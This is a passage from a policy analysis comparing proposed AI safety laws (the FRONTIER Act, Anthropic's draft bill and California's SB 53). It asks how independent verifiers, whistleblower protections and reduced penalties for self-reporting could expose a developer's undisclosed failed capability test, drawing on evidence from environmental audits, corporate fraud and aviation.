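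Suppose a verifier talks to the second team and learns about the 22 solved tasks. Depending on what it concluded, the bill offers several routes for the news:

- The next regular report must describe any material weakness the verifier has identified. The verifier's lead assessor must also certify that the report omits no material information.
- If the result means that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report.
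- If the verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model by emergency order.

The seven-day rule would probably matter more for failed tests than the 72-hour rule, which gets the most attention, because many laboratory results show that an earlier assessment was too optimistic and few show that a catastrophe is imminent.

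The bill also gives verifiers a reason to record problems. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to be safe enough, but it can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This might encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, much as patent lawyers overwhelm examiners with references.

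The access rule's weak point is that the developer has to grant access only "upon request". If a verifier never asked about hacking tests by other teams, it might never hear of the 22, and the developer wouldn't have broken the rule. The bill separately penalises material omissions from a report the developer must file after each assessment, but that report mainly summarises what the verifier found.

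Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court treated an uncorrected omission as a continuing violation, the maximum penalty would equal the developer's $250 million gain after 250 days.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately circulated a rival bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

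That deadline starts later than the FRONTIER Act's, which starts when the verifier determines that the risk exists. Read literally, the reported rule would let an evaluator that noticed a serious danger in the second week of a three-month assessment wait until the end to report it. The response would also be slower, because the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

The draft legislation is based on a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, though the framework has no 72-hour rule. Under the framework, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models, and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator wouldn't have a general right to search records or interview staff. It could test Model M with a debugging tool, but it would probably learn about the second team only by asking.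 It could publish its disagreements with the company, but not confidential details.

The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a common fund pay for their work.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports these ideas. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental auditors whom factories normally chose and paid. Many reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories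 reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose among licensed verifiers, though it requires conflict-of-interest rules. Cost is also a problem for both bills. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature market for independent evaluation doesn't exist yet.

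#### Where the bills stand

Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July 2026. The bill has six sponsors, three from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of them, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats take control of the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress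 ends that month, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

Anthropic's draft bill has no bill number. Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also called it weaker, but "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

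Semafor reported in September that senators from both parties were working on a separate bill, whose text wasn't public. Illinois already has a law requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### Employees who speak up

The second team's members know about the 22 solved tasks without any search or audit. California's SB 53 makes it safer for some employees to report what they know, but it protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in a product group who was trying out a debugging tool probably wouldn't qualify.

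A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't use a contract to prevent such a report.

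If the company retaliates and the employee sues, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The employee can recover legal fees but gets no reward.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing. This could help when senior managers haven't heard of a result, as with the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May 2026.

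Whistleblower protection may be weaker for failed tests, because California often allows a developer to leave a bad result out of its summary. If leaving out the hacking score of 22 breaks no law, an employee who reports the omission has to rely on the "specific and substantial danger" test, which a single score might not meet. Employees outside the covered group still have California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 preserves it for reports of violations, and there may be no violation to report. A clearer duty to disclose test results would also protect more whistleblowers.

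Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees often know what officials don't. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Most of the employees the study could identify said they had lost their jobs or suffered at work. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that SB 53 would produce more reports if it offered a reward.

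Withholding a result becomes much harder as more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If 12 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If only three know, it is 14%, about the chance of discovery at which the maximum EU fine would start to deter the company in the $250 million example. The true chances may be lower, because colleagues tend to share the same fears and loyalties. A company can therefore protect a secret by keeping the team small, but this also makes it harder to learn from its own tests.

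Protecting whistleblowers costs the state little beyond investigating mistaken or malicious reports. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly figures on reports from covered employees, which should give some idea of how often these employees use the law.

Other laws differ in whether they protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act does not, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees. The forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a part on whistleblowers, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no whistleblower protections in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. Anthropic's draft does protect whistleblowers, which makes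 it stronger on this point, although critics call it the weaker bill.

### Lower penalties for owning up

A company that regrets hiding a result may stay silent because confessing would bring the full fine. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a regulator can reduce the fine for companies that confess without making it cheaper to break the law. Suppose the fine is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, so breaking the law costs an average of $1 million in fines. If the regulator charges companies that confess slightly less than $1 million, they will prefer to confess, and breaking the law will still cost about as much as before. The regulator also gets the information and saves the cost of an investigation.

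The discount may not be enough if confessing has other costs. Take the company that hid a failed test to avoid a $250 million delay, and suppose it faces the maximum EU fine of $1.8 billion with a 20% chance of discovery. Its expected fine is $360 million. If it confesses, it suffers the delay after all, so it will do so only if the reduced fine is below $110 million. If the chance of discovery is under 14%, the expected fine is less than $250 million, and the company won't confess even if the regulator waives the fine completely. (This assumes that a result discovered much later would no longer delay anything.)

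The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered such discounts since 1995. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. This fits the calculation above, since companies report more readily when they expect to be caught.

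The evidence on what companies self-report is less encouraging. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the agency discovered on its own and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. An AI developer might similarly report a late form but withhold the 22 solved tasks.

Aviation has had more success in getting people to report honest mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it involved no accident or crime. NASA has received well over a million reports, many about near misses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. A similar system would suit an engineer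 who had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, but it would do less about a company that deliberately hid a result.

Leniency can also protect a company that hasn't fixed the problem. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under a separate FAA programme that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. The agency later proposed a $10.2 million fine.

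SB 53 doesn't mention self-reporting. Lowering the penalty for developers that self-report would achieve little anyway, because the delay, the publicity and possible lawsuits matter much more to them than a $1 million penalty.

Kolt and colleagues propose a different incentive, under which only developers that share safety information can see what others have shared about risks and safeguards. Model N's developer might report the three attacks on its filter to learn which attacks had beaten its competitors' filters. But it could also share only a few harmless findings and still read everyone else's, so someone would have to check that contributions were useful.

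### Which measures can reveal an unknown test?

The table supposes that the regulator has never heard of the second team's test of Model M.

| Measure | Could it reveal the test? | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, if it covers every run | The testing software logs the run and the regulator compares the log with the Model Report |
| Raw samples | No | At most, a reader notices the missing debugging tool and asks about it |
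| Regulator's own testing | No, but it could reveal the same weakness | Officials think of using a debugging tool |
| Demands for documents | Yes | The question is broad enough and the company searches honestly |
| Independent evaluators | Yes, if they can see records and talk to staff | The evaluator asks about other teams' tests |
| Protected employee reports | Yes | Someone who knows considers the result important and feels safe reporting it |
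| Lower penalties for self-reporting | Yes | The company knows about the result and expects someone to find it |

Of those listed in the table, only employees can reveal the test even if the regulator doesn't ask the right question and the company doesn't cooperate. Their reports also make other measures more useful. An official who gets a tip that "another team got 22" can demand that team's records, and a company that fears a tip has more reason to disclose the test first.

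If nobody at the company noticed a bad result, employees can't report it and the company can't confess to it. A log could still contain the result, and someone could search the log later, as Anthropic did with its 140,000 old runs.
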